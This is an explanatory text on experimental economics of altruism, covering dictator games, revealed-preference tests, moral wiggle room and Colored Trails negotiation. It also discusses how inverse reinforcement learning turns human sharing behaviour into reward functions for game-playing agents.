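Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, separated these motives by varying what a gift cost. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens with an anonymous partner in eight or eleven problems. A token might be worth 3 points to the student and 1 to her partner, or the other way round. Each point was worth 10 cents, and students were paid for one randomly chosen problem.

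Students acting as dictators passed 8.5 per cent of their tokens on average when they lost four points for each point their partner gained. They passed between 17 and 24 per cent when they lost one point for each point gained, as in an ordinary dictator game, and 37 per cent when they lost a quarter of a point.

Andreoni and Miller then tested whether each student's choices were consistent with one another. Suppose a student has 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to her or 1 to her partner. She chooses payoffs of (15,35), with her own listed first. In a second problem the values are reversed, and she chooses (35,15). No reward that rises with both players' payoffs could produce both choices. In the first problem she turned down (60,20), which gives both players more than (35,15), so she must prefer (15,35) to (35,15). In the second she turned down (20,60), which gives both more than (15,35),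 so she must prefer (35,15) to (15,35). The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that appear only across a chain of choices.

Only 18 of the 176 students violated this axiom or one of two related ones, and only three did so by more than a small margin. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78 per cent of simulated students who chose at random failed with eight problems and 95 per cent with eleven. Andreoni and Miller conclude that altruism can be rational, in the sense that a stable preference over the two payoffs could explain what nearly everyone did. But passing the test doesn't show why someone gives, since a student who always gave away a quarter of her tokens because she thought the experimenters expected it would also pass.

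Many students followed one of three simple rules exactly, and Andreoni and Miller assigned each of the others to the nearest rule:

| Rule | Equivalent reward | Followed it exactly | Exactly or nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Own payoff | 22.7% | 47.2% |
| Equalise payoffs | The smaller payoff | 14.2% | 30.4% |
| Give tokens to whoever gets more points from them | Sum of the payoffs | 6.2% | 22.4% |

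### From a fitted preference to a reward

Andreoni and Miller fitted a formula to the choices of the students who followed no rule exactly. In this formula, a measures selfishness and a lower ρ gives more weight to the smaller payoff. Wei and colleagues later used the same formula for agents in Cleanup. The table shows the fitted values and the share of tokens they imply a student would give at three prices.

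| Group | a | ρ | Price of 1/3 | Price of 1 | Price of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly selfish | 0.758 | 0.621 | 23% | 5% | 1% |
| Nearly equalising | 0.654 | −0.350 | 32% | 38% | 45% |
| Nearly total-maximising | 0.576 | 0.669 | 78% | 28% | 4% |

The nearly equalising students give more tokens when the price of giving is higher, because raising the partner's payoff then takes more tokens. They would look like the most generous group in an ordinary dictator game, where the price is always 1, but at a price of one third the nearly total-maximising students give more than twice as much as they do.

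To turn a fitted preference into a reward, a designer computes both players' payoffs and puts them into the formula. With the nearly equalising values, (8,8) is worth 8 and (10,2) is worth 5.1, so the agent gives up 2 units to give the other player 6 more. The agent's altruism weight changes with the payoffs. When both players have the same amount, a small gain for the other player counts 0.53 times as much as an equal gain for the agent. At (10,2) it counts 4.6 times as much, and at (2,10) only 0.06 times. Because the weight changes, the formula can predict partial gifts at a price of 1, unlike a constant weight.

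The designer must also choose whose preference to use. An agent built on the average of these groups might match average giving without behaving like any of the people in them, and Andreoni and Miller warn that a model that predicts aggregate behavior well may not explain individuals. The formula also leaves out spite. In an extra test with 34 students, Andreoni and Miller fixed how many tokens each player would get and let the student choose what a token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Eight students chose less than the maximum at least once, lowering both players' payoffs, mostly when the partner would get more than they would.

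Andreoni and Miller's estimates did reasonably well in a different game. Andreoni and Miller used them to predict that between 6 and 22 per cent of choices in a prisoner's dilemma would be cooperative, and in an earlier experiment 20 per cent were. But when they compared their predictions with other dictator games, they left out two prominent experiments that used a double-blind procedure, which hides each person's decision even from the experimenters. Average gifts in those experiments were only 9 and 15 per cent. The formula has no term for who is watching, so it would predict the same gift with or without the procedure.

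### Adding an option to take

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) changed the available options instead of the price. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5 that she could share in steps of 50 cents. In other versions, she could also take some of the recipient's money. Taking appears in the table as a negative transfer.

| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
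|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Could also take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Could also take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Could take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

These results are hard to explain with a reward that depends only on final payoffs. A dictator who gives $1 in the first version prefers (9,6) to (10,5). Adding (11,4) should not make her choose (10,5), and if she gave because she disliked being so far ahead, (11,4) should appeal to her even less. Yet the share of givers fell by half. List's averages imply that about a fifth of dictators took the dollar and about 45 per cent neither gave nor took, up from the 29 per cent who gave nothing in the first version. The noisy-choice rule doesn't predict that increase either, because under that rule an extra option makes every other option less likely. With only 24 dictators in the first version, the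 increase could be due to chance, but the fall in giving was statistically significant.

Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that adding an option to take could turn giving into taking. In the version closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Bardsley favours the explanation that the gifts are an artefact of the experiment, because people take the available options as clues to what they are supposed to do. Someone whose only choice is how much to give may reasonably conclude that she should give something.

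Engel's meta-analysis found that a taking option had no significant effect on giving. FORRT's *Dictator games*, a record of attempts to reproduce that analysis, lists a 2014 reanalysis by Zhang and Ortmann, who questioned how Engel had coded the option and found that it significantly reduced giving.

If cues in the experiment prompt people to give, people who don't know they are in an experiment should give less. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes a test in which one stranger gave people chips and they could pass some to another stranger. Both strangers were working with the researchers. None of the 60 people who were unaware of the experiment gave any chips away. This is a single study of one population, and sharing a windfall with a passer-by may not have occurred to the participants, so it doesn't show that people in laboratories don't care about recipients.

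### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, let the dictator avoid learning how her choice would affect the recipient. In the open version, she could take $6 and leave the recipient $1, or give them both $5. In the hidden version, her own payoffs were the same, but there was an even chance that the recipient's had been swapped, which made the $6 option better for both players. She could click a button to find out for free.

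A dictator who cares about the recipient's payoff should click to see it. Choosing (5,5) over (6,1) requires an altruism weight of at least one quarter, and any weight above that makes looking worthwhile. With a weight of 0.4, for example, taking the $6 without looking has an expected value of 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2. If she looks, she can choose (5,5) when the players' interests conflict and (6,5) when they don't. These are worth 7 and 8, for an average of 7.5.

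In the open version, 74 per cent chose the equal split. In the hidden version, about half did not click, and only 37 per cent chose the equal split when interests conflicted. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to others or to themselves.

But clicking takes some effort and delays payment, and people may judge someone who fails to find out less harshly than someone who deliberately chooses not to know. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?*, removed these differences by making each dictator open one of two folders, one marked as revealing the recipient's payoffs and the other as not revealing them. They also used a double-blind procedure. When interests conflicted, the share of dictators choosing the equal split fell from 78 per cent in the open version to 22 per cent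 in the hidden one, and 53 per cent of dictators chose not to know. These percentages are imprecise because the experiment had only 27 dictators across all versions.

Later studies suggest a smaller effect. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions, found that 40 per cent of people avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others, and that altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points as a result. The original experiment had found a fall of 37 points, but the meta-analysis is a much better guide to the typical effect because of its size.

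### Norms and the concern that remains

List thinks the available options change which social norm applies, and he does not conclude that people care only about money. When a dictator can only give, keeping everything is the most selfish thing she can do with money an experimenter has just handed her. When she can also take from the recipient, keeping only her own money looks moderate.

An invented example shows how much such a norm could change a dictator's choices without any concern for the recipient. Suppose a dictator wants money but would pay $1.25 to avoid choosing the most selfish option available. If she can only give, she gives 50 cents, because $9.50 is better than $10 minus $1.25. If she can also take $1, she neither gives nor takes, because $10 is better than $11 minus $1.25. If she can take up to $5, she takes $4.50. In List's corresponding versions, the median dictators gave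 $1, gave nothing and took $4.50, respectively. To reproduce this behaviour, an agent would have to consider the options it rejects as well as the payoffs from the one it chooses.

The same rule fails when the money is earned. In that version, both players first spent 30 minutes sorting mail for a charity fundraiser. 66 per cent of dictators then neither gave nor took, whereas our invented dictator would still take $4.50. People may have followed a norm against taking earnings, or cared more about a recipient who had worked for the money. The rule also can't explain why Andreoni and Miller's 11 total-maximising students gave away all their tokens whenever these were worth more to their partners, because giving one token would have been enough to avoid the most selfish option.

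The hidden-payoff experiments are also consistent with some dictators caring about the recipient. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment, 75 per cent of the dictators who looked and found that interests conflicted chose the equal split. These dictators had chosen to look, so the figure doesn't apply to everyone. In Larson and Capra's smaller experiment, only 40 per cent of the corresponding group chose the equal split.

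In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) distinguish three reasons why hiding consequences might reduce generosity. A dictator may worry less about how she looks, believe that norms are less strict, or expect to feel less guilt. They propose that her response depends jointly on her concern for others and her concern about her image. If a designer turns these choices into a reward, a guilt term that applies only to known harms would reward an agent for avoiding information about the consequences of its actions, whereas a weight on the other player's expected payoff would give it a reason to seek that information.

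### When payoffs are hard to read

Even a dictator who cares only about payoffs may misjudge how large they are. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, Witzig (2024) tested whether such errors could change how altruistic people appear. Each of 300 students made 240 choices between money for themselves and money for another person. Witzig randomly assigned half of them to see plain amounts, such as €4.66, and the other half to see the same amounts as sums to add up, such as €3.52 + €1.14.

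Students who saw plain amounts chose the money for themselves 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for those who saw sums. The first group was evenly split when the amount for themselves was 0.474 times the amount for the other person, and the second when it was 0.528 times. These ratios correspond directly to altruism weights, so a researcher who ignored how the amounts were displayed would conclude that the second group cared for others about 11 per cent more.

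Witzig favours the explanation that people combine what they see with what they expect to see, and rely more on expectations when the numbers are harder to read. Suppose a student values a euro for the other person at 0.6 of a euro for herself, which is an altruism weight of 0.6. She must choose between €7 for herself and €10 for the other person. The ratio of her amount to the other person's is 0.7, which is above her weight, so she should take the money. But if she expects ratios of about 0.5 and gives that expectation as much weight as the actual numbers, she perceives a ratio of about 0.59 and gives the money away. An observer who assumes she read the amounts correctly will conclude that her altruism weight is at least 0.7. If she had expected the two amounts to be equal, the same imprecision would have made her look more selfish.

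Allowing for random mistakes doesn't solve this problem. Under the noisy-choice rule, a player chooses each of two equally valued options half the time, however large σ is. The rule can therefore fit a shift in this 50–50 point only through a change in the altruism weight. An agent that was given that weight but could read payoffs exactly would be generous partly because the players had difficulty with arithmetic.

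To check that the display was responsible, Witzig gave the students the same numbers in a task with no recipient, asking whether one number was larger than half of another. Those who saw sums were right 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 97.0 per cent for plain numbers, and their errors went in the same direction as in the sharing task. They chose the number that had been their own payoff 35.1 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent in the other group. Witzig could not tell from the sharing choices alone whether the sums had made students less certain about the payoffs or about how much they cared for the other person. The two tasks together suggested that the students were less certain about the payoffs.

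## A tile-trading game: predicting who will accept a trade

A negotiator can also use an estimate of how much people care about others. Someone who cares about the other side may accept a trade that a selfish person would refuse, so a negotiator who can predict this can ask for more. In *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004) built an early agent that learned from human play how people weigh their own scores against other players' scores. It used this to predict which trades people would accept and choose which ones to offer.

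### The board and the offer

The agent played Colored Trails, a game that Grosz and Kraus designed to study how people and programs make decisions in groups. Two players stand on a four-by-four board of coloured squares, and each tries to reach a goal square. To move to a neighbouring square, a player must give up a tile of that square's colour. Each player starts with four random tiles and may lack a colour that the other player has. A player earns 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each unused tile, and loses 10 for each square left between them and the goal. Participants earned one cent per point.

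One player, the allocator, can propose a single exchange of tiles. The other, the deliberator, accepts or rejects it, and the game ends. If the deliberator rejects it, both players score whatever their original tiles allow. Participants did not know who they were playing and never met the same person twice in the same role, so a deliberator had little reason to expect a favour in return.

Gal and colleagues described each proposed trade by four features, all from the deliberator's point of view:

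- Own gain is her score with the trade minus her score without it.
- Joint gain is the change in the two players' total score.
- Final lead is her score after the trade minus the allocator's.
- Lead in gains is her gain from the trade minus the allocator's gain.

The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get u, the utility of accepting. The probability of acceptance is then

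1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u)).

This S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, is the noisy-choice rule for two options when rejecting is worth 0 and σ = 1. A deliberator therefore accepts more than half the time whenever u is above 0.

### Sorting responses into types

Gal and colleagues assumed that there were a few types of deliberator, each with its own weights, because a single set of weights would describe many people badly and a separate set for each person would require many games with that person. They did not know which type had produced which response, so they used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the types and improving the weights.

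Suppose two types are equally common, and one would accept a particular trade 90 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. If the deliberator accepts, the probability that she belongs to the more willing type is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. The algorithm calculates this probability for every game and averages the results to get a new estimate of how common each type is. It then adjusts each type's weights to predict the responses better, counting this game three times as heavily for the more willing type as for the other. It repeats both steps until the predictions stop improving.

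The training data came from 32 people who played 192 games. Gal and colleagues used a model with two types because a model with three gave one type almost no probability.

| Model | Share | Own gain | Joint gain | Final lead | Lead in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 100% | 7.00 | 5.42 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| Two types: final-lead type | 36% | 3.00 | 5.13 | 4.61 | 0.46 |
| Two types: relative-gain type | 63% | 3.13 | 4.95 | 0.47 | 3.30 |

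These types describe responses more than people, because the algorithm treated each game separately. The same participant could count mainly towards one type in one game and the other in the next.

Gal and colleagues call both types in the two-type model partially altruistic because both put high weight on joint gain. They say the deliberator in the one-type model "would hurt the other to do better". But Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010), in *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, report the same four numbers and conclude that this deliberator "cares about both players' outcome".

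Both readings fit the numbers because the features overlap. Joint gain plus lead in gains equals twice the deliberator's own gain, so a weight of 2 on own gain alone gives every trade the same utility as a weight of 1 on joint gain and 1 on lead in gains. A purely selfish deliberator could therefore look like someone who cares about the group but also likes to come out ahead. Before fitting the weights, Gal and colleagues rescaled each feature to run from −1 to 1 across the data. The features still overlap after rescaling, apart from a constant that depends on the most extreme trades in the data and not on anyone's motives.

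The change in u when the allocator gets one more point is more informative. That point raises joint gain by 1 but lowers both of the deliberator's leads by 1. If all four features had the same range, the final-lead type's altruism weight would be less than 0.01 and the relative-gain type's would be about 0.10. Gal and colleagues do not report the ranges, so these figures are a rough guide. Still, a high weight on joint gain is poor evidence of altruism when the weights on being ahead are also high.

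### Playing against new people

Ten new participants then took part in 21 different games. Four allocators played each game with the same board and tiles: the learned agent, a person, and two programs based on game theory. One program, the equilibrium player, proposed the trade that was best for itself without leaving the deliberator worse off. The other, the Nash bargaining player, proposed the trade that maximized the product of the two players' gains. The experimenters let participants assume they were always playing a person.

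| Allocator | Total points | Accepted | Rejected | No offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| People | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Equilibrium | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The learned agent earned 18 per cent more than people, but the sample was small and the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The gap of 440 points is roughly what an allocator would gain by reaching the goal in four more games, and people made no offer in four games. The learned agent's advantage over the equilibrium player is more convincing. In one game, the allocator would have scored 75 and the deliberator 150 without a trade. The learned agent proposed a trade that gave them 170 each, and the deliberator accepted. The equilibrium player proposed 180 for itself and slightly more than 150 for the deliberator, who refused.

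### Asking for a favour

In another game, the allocator would have scored 45 and the deliberator 170 without a trade. The learned agent proposed a trade that changed these scores to 70 and 150, and the deliberator accepted, giving up 20 points so that the allocator could gain 25. A deliberator with a constant altruism weight would accept this trade only if the weight were above 0.8, while one with inequity aversion would accept it if β, her dislike of being ahead, were above 0.44.

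To see how the fitted model explains her choice, we have to rescale the features. For illustration, we assume in the table that each feature ranged from −150 to 150 points in the data, so rescaling divides it by 150.

| Feature | Points | Rescaled | Adds to u, final-lead type | Adds to u, relative-gain type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain | −20 | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Joint gain | 5 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
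| Final lead | 80 | 0.53 | 2.46 | 0.25 |
| Lead in gains | −45 | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.99 |
| Total | | | 2.09 | −0.99 |
| Probability of accepting | | | 89% | 27% |

On these assumptions, the model attributes the acceptance mainly to the deliberator remaining far ahead. Removing joint gain would lower the final-lead type's probability of accepting only from 89 to 87 per cent, while removing final lead would lower it to 41 per cent. Other ranges would change these figures, but joint gain is unlikely to matter much, because 5 points is small when reaching the goal earns 100. It could even count against the trade, since a gain of 5 would rescale to −0.63 if joint gain ran from −50 to 250.

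The weight on final lead means that deliberators who end up well ahead are more likely to accept, not that she accepted because she enjoys being ahead. The trade cut her lead from 125 points to 80, so someone who wanted the largest possible lead would have refused. The model does not account for this drop because it includes only her lead after the trade. Deliberators who end up well ahead might dislike such a large gap, feel secure enough to do a favour, or not care much about 20 points when they have 170. The model can predict acceptance without determining which of these is true.

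The training data contained only one example of a deliberator agreeing to a favour like this, but the agent asked for such favours four times and, as predicted, got them every time. If each favour brought in about 25 points, the four account for around 100 of the 440 points by which the agent beat people.

### Predicting altruism and acquiring it

The learned agent did not itself care about the deliberator. It chose the trade with the highest value of

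P(accept) × own score with the trade + (1 − P(accept)) × own score without it.

The deliberator's score affects this formula only through the probability that she accepts. If that probability were 50 per cent for the favour above, proposing it would be worth 57.5 points to the agent. A trade that lowered her score by 60 points instead of 20 would be worth as much to the agent if she were equally likely to accept. An agent that maximised its own score would refuse the same favour if it were the deliberator, because accepting would lower its score by 20 points.

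The request alone would not reveal this. The favour raises the total score, so an allocator with any altruism weight below 1.25 would also want the trade. To tell whether an agent has acquired a preference or only learned to predict it, one has to examine its reward or test it in situations where helping lowers its own score.

A designer could give an agent the preference by using the fitted utility as its reward. Gal and colleagues mention a related use of their model, which is to generate humanlike play. An agent with this reward would accept some trades that helped the other player but lowered its own score. It would also inherit any other preferences reflected in the weights, including any desire to do better than the other player.

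Other researchers have written concern for others into Colored Trails agents by hand. In 2010, Gal and colleagues described one for repeated games in which players could break their promises. Its reward included the other player's expected score, which received more weight as that player proved more helpful and reliable. The agent averaged 143 points against people, while people averaged 136 against one another, a difference that was not statistically significant.

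People may design agents that are less helpful than people are themselves. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2004), in *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making*, compared students playing a four-player version of the game with agents written by other students at the same university. Among players who could reach the goal without help, 11 per cent of the people made no exchanges, compared with 81 per cent of the agents. Some design teams were told that part of the other players' scores would count towards their agent's own, but their agents behaved no differently.

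Grosz and colleagues also tested highly cooperative agents of their own, which nearly always agreed to requests for tiles. On a board where three players needed a tile from the fourth, groups of four such agents averaged 223 points each. When a student-designed agent replaced one of them, it averaged 198 while the cooperative agents averaged 169. On a board where everyone needed help, however, the cooperative agents did better, with 193 points to the student-designed agent's 151. The cooperative agents were therefore open to exploitation mainly when other players didn't need their help.

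### Generosity or a mistaken belief

Deliberators rejected only one of the 17 offers that people made in the evaluation, so those people may have offered more than they needed to. They may have been generous, or wrongly expected deliberators to refuse anything less. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, tried to separate these explanations. Their model gives each allocator one set of weights for how she values the two players' gains and another for how she believes the deliberator values them. The value of an offer is her utility from the trade multiplied by her estimate of the probability that the deliberator will accept.

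Ficici and Pfeffer proved that an observer could in principle recover both sets of weights. When the allocator is sure that the deliberator will accept an offer, its value to her depends only on her own preferences. Her beliefs about the deliberator also affect the value of offers that she thinks might be refused. The proof assumes that the model is right and that the observer can see choices over every possible offer.

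They fitted the model to 536 offers from sessions with 69 people, using a version of the game in which the deliberator might also have an offer from someone else. The model fitted worse when they assumed that allocators expected deliberators to share the allocators' preferences than when they left out beliefs altogether. It fitted slightly better when they allowed beliefs to be wrong than when they assumed beliefs were correct, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.07). The model leaves out risk aversion, which could lead an allocator to make a generous offer just to be safe.

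Ficici and Pfeffer's estimates for deliberators give another reason to doubt that the deliberators in the 2004 study were partially altruistic. They used only two features, the deliberator's own gain and the allocator's gain, which do not overlap as the earlier four did. Both types of deliberator had a negative weight on the allocator's gain. The scoring and the competing offers differed, though, so the two studies may have measured different behaviour.

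### Repaying a favour or inviting one

When players meet repeatedly, a generous trade may repay a past favour or invite a future one. Gal and Pfeffer (2007) studied this in *Modeling Reciprocal Behavior in Human Bilateral Negotiation*, with ten people who played 287 games in sequences of four to ten rounds. The two players swapped roles after each round.

Their model gives each player a merit score, which rises when she gives her partner more than the Nash bargaining trade would and falls when she gives less. The feature for rewarding past behaviour is the partner's gain multiplied by the partner's merit. A 50-point gain adds 10 to this feature if the partner's merit is 0.2 and subtracts 10 if it is −0.2. The feature for seeking future return is the number of points a player can expect in later rounds as a result of what she does now.

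| Model | Prediction error | Actual offer in model's top quarter | Responses predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights learned from one-shot games | 27.2 | 42% | 68% |
| Own and other's gain, refitted | 26.5 | 46% | 66% |
| Also rewards past behaviour | 24.3 | 42% | 72% |
| Also seeks future return | 24.3 | 51% | 70% |
| Also does both | 24.4 | 50% | 66% |

The weights from one-shot games had the largest prediction error, so altruism estimated from single encounters did not predict behaviour well in repeated ones. Adding either kind of reciprocity reduced the error by the same amount. Gal and Pfeffer conclude that seeking future return matters more, because it predicted offers better. But rewarding past behaviour predicted responses slightly better, and ten people are too few to establish which matters more.

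Friendship raises a similar problem, because friends may care more about each other and also expect to meet again. Marzo, Gal and colleagues (2004), in *Social Preferences in Relational Contexts*, found that friends played Colored Trails differently from strangers. Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009), in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, separated the two motives in online experiments that did not use Colored Trails. Altruism towards friends raised giving by 52 per cent relative to random strangers. Expecting to interact again added another 24 per cent in games where giving increased the players' total payoff.

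### The same trade in a different setting

The way a game presents a trade can change how generous people are, even when partners are anonymous and meet only once. Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Task Contexts on the Decision-making of Humans and Computers*, gave 32 people the same set of possible trades, either on the Colored Trails board or as a table of payoffs. The average offer on the board would have gained the allocator 82 points and the deliberator 48, compared with 98 and 36 in the table. On the board, 15 per cent of offers matched the equilibrium player's, compared with 59 per cent in the table. Showing the payoffs alongside the board made no significant difference, so people were not more generous on the board simply because they couldn't see what each trade was worth.

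Poor bargaining can also look like generosity. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had six language models from 2025 play a version of Colored Trails in which each player's aim was to maximise its own score. On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone while the other needed help. When the players could make enforceable contracts to pay for each other's moves, the weaker player's average score rose by 68 per cent, but the stronger player's did not change significantly. Wyse and colleagues suggest the models may have failed to see how to exploit the stronger position and settled for balanced terms. An observer who assumed the stronger player was a skilled negotiator could mistake those terms for concern about the weaker one.

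## A cooking game played by two cultural groups

Gal and colleagues' agent could predict how people would weigh its score against their own, but did not acquire any concern for them. Oliveira and colleagues tried to give agents that concern, using reward functions estimated from people's play in the cooking game. They also compared two groups of players, because they think an AI system should learn the values of the community it works in, as a child does, instead of following one universal code.

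Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 US residents online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, meaning that they or their ancestors were born in Latin America. Earlier research describes Latinos in the United States as more collectivist on average than White people, emphasizing group welfare more and personal achievement less. The researchers therefore predicted that Latino players would share more onions.

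### Three one-minute rounds

Players first had to show in an interactive tutorial that they could move around the kitchen, carry ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup. The other chef was a program, but according to the University of Washington, players didn't know this. In rounds 1 and 3, players controlled the left-hand chef, who had the short path to the onions, and the program called for help. In round 2, they controlled the right-hand chef, and the program was randomly assigned either to leave onions on the bridge for them or to keep all the onions.

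Oliveira and colleagues measured sharing as the number of onions a player put on the bridge for each soup she delivered. In round 1, Latino players averaged 0.24 and White players 0.14. If the groups did not differ, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The researchers set their sample size after looking at the gap among the first 100 participants, so the true probability may be slightly higher, but probably not by enough to matter.

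The groups still overlapped a great deal. The standard deviations were 0.28 for Latino players and 0.21 for White players, both larger than the averages. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, puts the gap between the averages at 0.40 standard deviations. If sharing followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen Latino player would share more than a randomly chosen White player about 61 per cent of the time.

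Sharing roughly doubled between rounds 1 and 3 among players who received help, but not among the others. Because help was assigned at random, something about receiving it must have caused the increase. Every player had made the long walk in round 2, so experiencing the other chef's disadvantage was apparently not enough to increase sharing. Players who received help may have wanted to repay it, but there are other possible explanations. Receiving onions also showed them how the bridge worked and that at least one other player used it to share, so some may have been following what looked like the custom of the game, and others may have understood the bridge for the first time.

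Latino players tended to share more in the later rounds too, but the difference was significant only in round 1. A minute in the other kitchen may have affected sharing more than cultural background did, or the random help may have added enough variation to hide a remaining difference. The agents learned only from round 1, so their rewards reflect how people behaved in the first minute with a new game and a new partner.

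### From onions to training data

Oliveira and colleagues cut each player's first round into traces, each starting when the player picks up an onion and ending when she drops it in her own pot or on the bridge. They removed the moments when she stood still. This left 2,958 traces, of which 476, or 16 per cent, ended at the bridge. They made four training sets: traces from Latino players, traces from White players, traces that ended in sharing, and traces that ended in cooking. For comparison, they used the sharing traces to train a "fully altruistic" agent and the cooking traces to train a "non-altruistic" one.

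These counts are hard to reconcile with the averages for the two groups. If 476 onions went to the bridge, 2,482 went into players' own pots, enough for at most 827 soups. That makes at least 0.58 shared onions per soup, but the group averages of 0.24 and 0.14 combine to only about 0.18. An average of individual ratios can differ from a ratio of totals, and players who gave away so many onions that they delivered no soup have no ratio. The figures could be consistent if there were several such players and the averages excluded them or counted them as zero. The averages may instead measure the share of onions each player gave away, since 0.18 is close to 16 per cent. The explanation matters because a few very generous players would strongly influence the traces but have little or no effect on the published averages.

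At each moment in a trace, 18 numbers describe the situation:

- Six give the player's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove, with two coordinates for each.
- Four show which way she is facing.
- Four show whether she is carrying an onion along the shortest path from her starting position to the stove and, if so, how far she has got.
- Four are yes-or-no answers: whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in her pot, whether she has an onion, and whether the other chef has one.

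A small neural network combines these 18 numbers into 200 intermediate values, then combines those into a single number, the reward. Unlike a weighted sum, the network can represent interactions between features. For example, it could reward an onion on the bridge only when the other chef doesn't already have one.

### Learning from where people go

Oliveira and colleagues trained the network with maximum-entropy deep inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner introduced in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015). It applies the noisy-choice rule to whole paths instead of single actions:

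probability of a path ∝ exp(sum of the rewards along the path).

Suppose a player holding an onion has only two paths, one to her pot and one to the bridge. If the total reward along the path to the pot is 1.65 higher than along the path to the bridge, she shares 16 per cent of the time.

The method is named for how it chooses among the many probability distributions over paths that would match people's average behaviour. It picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random, and so assumes as little as possible beyond the data. The exponential formula follows from this choice, which determines the distribution over paths but not the reward function behind it.

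The training works as follows:

1. Start with arbitrary network weights and calculate the reward for each state.
2. Train a policy to collect as much of this reward as it can.
3. Count how often the policy visits each state.
4. Subtract these counts from the number of times people visited the same states.
5. Adjust the network so that rewards rise in states that people visited more often than the policy did, and fall in states that they visited less often.
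6. Repeat from step 2 with the new rewards.

In the example with two paths, suppose the rewards for reaching the pot and the bridge both start at 0. The policy shares half the time, while people share 16 per cent of the time. The difference for the bridge is 0.16 − 0.50 = −0.34, and the difference for the pot is +0.34. The algorithm adds these differences to the rewards, so the gap between the two rewards becomes 0.68 and the policy shares 34 per cent of the time. After another adjustment, it shares 26 per cent of the time. The adjustments shrink as the policy approaches 16 per cent and stop when it gets there.

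With a network, the algorithm cannot set each state's reward separately. It passes the differences back through the network to change its weights, so adjusting the reward for one state also affects states with similar features. Oliveira and colleagues also used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. When several reward functions fit the traces equally well, weight decay favours the one with smaller weights, whether or not it is closer to what the players wanted.

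Wulfmeier and colleagues found that their method matched or beat earlier ones on small test problems, using demonstrations in which 30 per cent of the actions were random. The demonstrations were computer-generated, so they knew the true reward and could check the method's answer against it. Nobody knows the true reward of a person playing the cooking game. Oliveira and colleagues instead checked how closely each policy's paths resembled people's paths, which tests imitation.

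Oliveira and colleagues also changed step 2. Instead of calculating a policy that follows the noisy-choice rule, as Wulfmeier and colleagues did, they used proximal policy optimisation, a trial-and-error method that searches for the policy with the highest expected reward. This change can affect how generous an agent is, even if the learned reward stays the same. In the two-path example, an agent that follows the noisy-choice rule shares 16 per cent of the time, but an agent that always takes the more rewarding path never shares. Policies trained by trial and error usually keep some randomness, so the kitchen agents probably fell somewhere between these extremes.

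### The sharing ratio

To compare the four agents, Oliveira and colleagues took examples of sharing and cooking paths from the human traces. They rescaled each agent's learned rewards to run from 0 to 1 and calculated

sharing ratio = average reward per step on the sharing path ÷ average reward per step on the cooking path.

Suppose the rescaled rewards on a four-step sharing path are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.3. On a five-step cooking path they are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, which average 0.5. The sharing ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

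The agent trained on sharing traces had the highest ratio, followed by the agents trained on Latino players, White players and cooking traces. Oliveira and colleagues treat 0 and 1 as the extremes of the scale, but neither comparison agent reached them. They explain that the two paths share features, such as holding an onion and moving away from the onion store, which the network may reward whatever happens to the onion. If the last step of the sharing path in our example were worth 0, the path's average would still be 0.2 and the ratio 0.4.

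A ratio of 1 means that the two paths have the same average reward. An agent that found sharing more rewarding per step than cooking would score above 1. A ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that an agent shares 60 per cent of its onions, or that it values the other chef's soup 60 per cent as much as its own.

The ratio can change even when the agent's reasons for sharing do not. Both paths in the example start beside the onion store. If the reward for that first step rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the ratio would rise from 0.6 to 0.69, because the extra reward raises the average more on the sharing path, which is shorter. But the agent would have no more reason to share, since it would get the extra reward on either path. The ratio also ignores path length, although an agent that accumulates reward may prefer a long path to a short one with the same average.

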